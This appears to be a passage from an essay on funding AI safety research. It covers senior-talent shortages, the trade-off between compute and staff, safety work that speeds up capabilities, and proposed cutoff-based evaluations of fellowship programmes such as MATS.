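AI safety is short of experienced researchers rather than beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, although many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Organisations have much more trouble finding senior researchers to supervise the newcomers. They also lack research managers and heads of operations, and only a few dozen people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers.

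Goolsbee's warning therefore applies mainly to senior staff. A funder that pays for more junior positions will easily fill them, but one that offers experienced researchers higher pay may mostly move them from one employer to another. When staff left the UK AI Security Institute to start Resolution, the institute lost some of what Resolution gained. Hiring someone who had been making models more capable would add more to safety research than hiring from another safety team.

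AI models can now do part of the work, so a safety group can buy computing power instead of hiring another person. Safety groups use such a small share of the world's chips that their purchases hardly affect the price. If half of the $100 million in the earlier example went to computing, doubling the budget would buy twice as much computing but still only 54 percent more researchers.

How far this helps depends on what the models can't do. Suppose a researcher spends 60 percent of the time writing code and running experiments, and 40 percent choosing questions and checking results. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the researcher could produce at most

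1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much.

After that, people with good judgement would be in short supply. Żurek says that recent progress in AI is already shifting demand towards senior people. So Goolsbee's warning probably applies less to AI safety research as a whole than it did to aircraft engineering. It may increasingly apply to the field's most experienced people, though nobody has measured either effect.

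### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research could increase the risks from AI by helping companies build more powerful models sooner. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop it, but it also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which attracted enormous investment. Safety researchers still disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm.

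Suppose dangerous models are 60 months away, and safety researchers need 72 months to prepare for them. They will be 12 months late. A project saves them 6 months of work but also brings the dangerous models 2 months closer. They are then

(72 − 6) − (60 − 2) = 8 months late,

so the project helps. If it had brought the models 8 months closer, they would be 14 months late, and it would have done harm. A project can therefore make models more capable and still be worth funding, but nobody can measure these numbers well, and researchers may be too optimistic about their own work.

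Defenders of such research often say that companies would soon have developed the same method anyway. That may be true, but it weakens the case for a grant as much as the case against it. If a company would have found the method a month later, the grant brought both the benefits and the harm forward by only a month. The defence is stronger if the grant made the method public or led companies to use it more safely.

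Funders can reduce the risk by favouring work that is easier to separate from capabilities, such as incident-response plans. But even a good safety test can give developers a target for improving their models. Companies may also respond to better safety research by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model.

### What funders know about their own grants

Published evaluations of AI safety grants mostly count what grantees produced or ask them whether the money helped. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked for public results of grants from a fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Many grantees had little presence online, so Sempere often couldn't tell whether they had produced nothing or had not posted their work. The grant-by-grant assessments remained private.

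*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes that train people for AI safety careers. Funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes. None of the 17 had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part, and only two said how many people had answered the survey behind their main results. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term.

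MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If, for example, 60 percent of similar applicants had done so without MATS, the programme's effect would be only 20 percentage points. In one survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without pay, which suggests that many were already determined to enter the field.

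MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, replies that the main aim is to get people into the field faster. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10 percent of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. The head of Apollo Research says Apollo would not exist without MATS. These people know the programme well, but they can only guess what they would have done without it. MATS (2026) treats its newer survey results as an upper limit on the programme's effect, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

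*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports that in the funder's 2023 survey of people across the field, 60 percent of respondents named a programme it was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. But the survey went to people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it missed most of the people the programmes had failed to persuade. Coefficient Giving has also studied MATS in detail, according to comments on Thomas-Walters's audit, but has not published the results.

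There is even less evidence on whether AI companies use the methods that grants pay for. Funders could start with Azoulay and colleagues' approach and trace citations from each grant's papers to the technical reports that companies publish with their models. This would miss methods that companies use without saying so, but it would be better than counting papers.

### A study that funders could run now

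Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who narrowly missed out, as Howell did with energy companies. The programmes already have applicants' scores and contact details. Researchers could check, mostly through public profiles, who was working on AI safety 18 months later. They should publish their plan first, get applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data, and have someone who doesn't know who was accepted judge the outcomes.

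There is some evidence that applicants near the funding cutoff are hard to tell apart. In a comparison of a senior researcher's early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers with later ratings, the two strongest performers had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The main difficulty is numbers. MATS made about 120 offers to 2,200 applicants in its summer 2026 round. Suppose a study compared the 60 people who only just got in with the 60 who came closest, and half of the rejected group worked on AI safety anyway. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the study would need a difference of about

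2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 26 percentage points.

With ten rounds of that size, it could detect a difference of about 8 points, so the programmes would have to combine their data. MATS also lets its mentors rank their own applicants, so it has many small cutoffs instead of one.

Some people who run these programmes object that a few exceptional participants matter more than everyone else, and that these participants are never near the admissions cutoff. Thomas-Walters replies that they are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, so a cutoff study would be a better guide to whether a programme should accept ten more people than to whether it should exist. MATS has also argued that there is too little time before very powerful AI arrives to choose fellows at random, but a study of past applicants wouldn't require random selection.

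The same method would suit research grants. The Alignment Project, for example, shortlisted 41 applications that it did not fund. Evaluators should first ask those teams whether they did the project anyway, and who paid for it. If most of them did, the fund added less research than its list of funded projects suggests. In future rounds, a funder could accept the clearly best proposals and draw lots among the borderline ones, which would make the comparison between funded and unfunded teams much more convincing.

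Such a study still couldn't show whether companies cut their own safety research in response to the grants. Researchers would need to compare whole topics, as the NIH study did, to see whether companies did less research on the topics that happened to get more public money. They would also need companies to disclose their spending on each topic.
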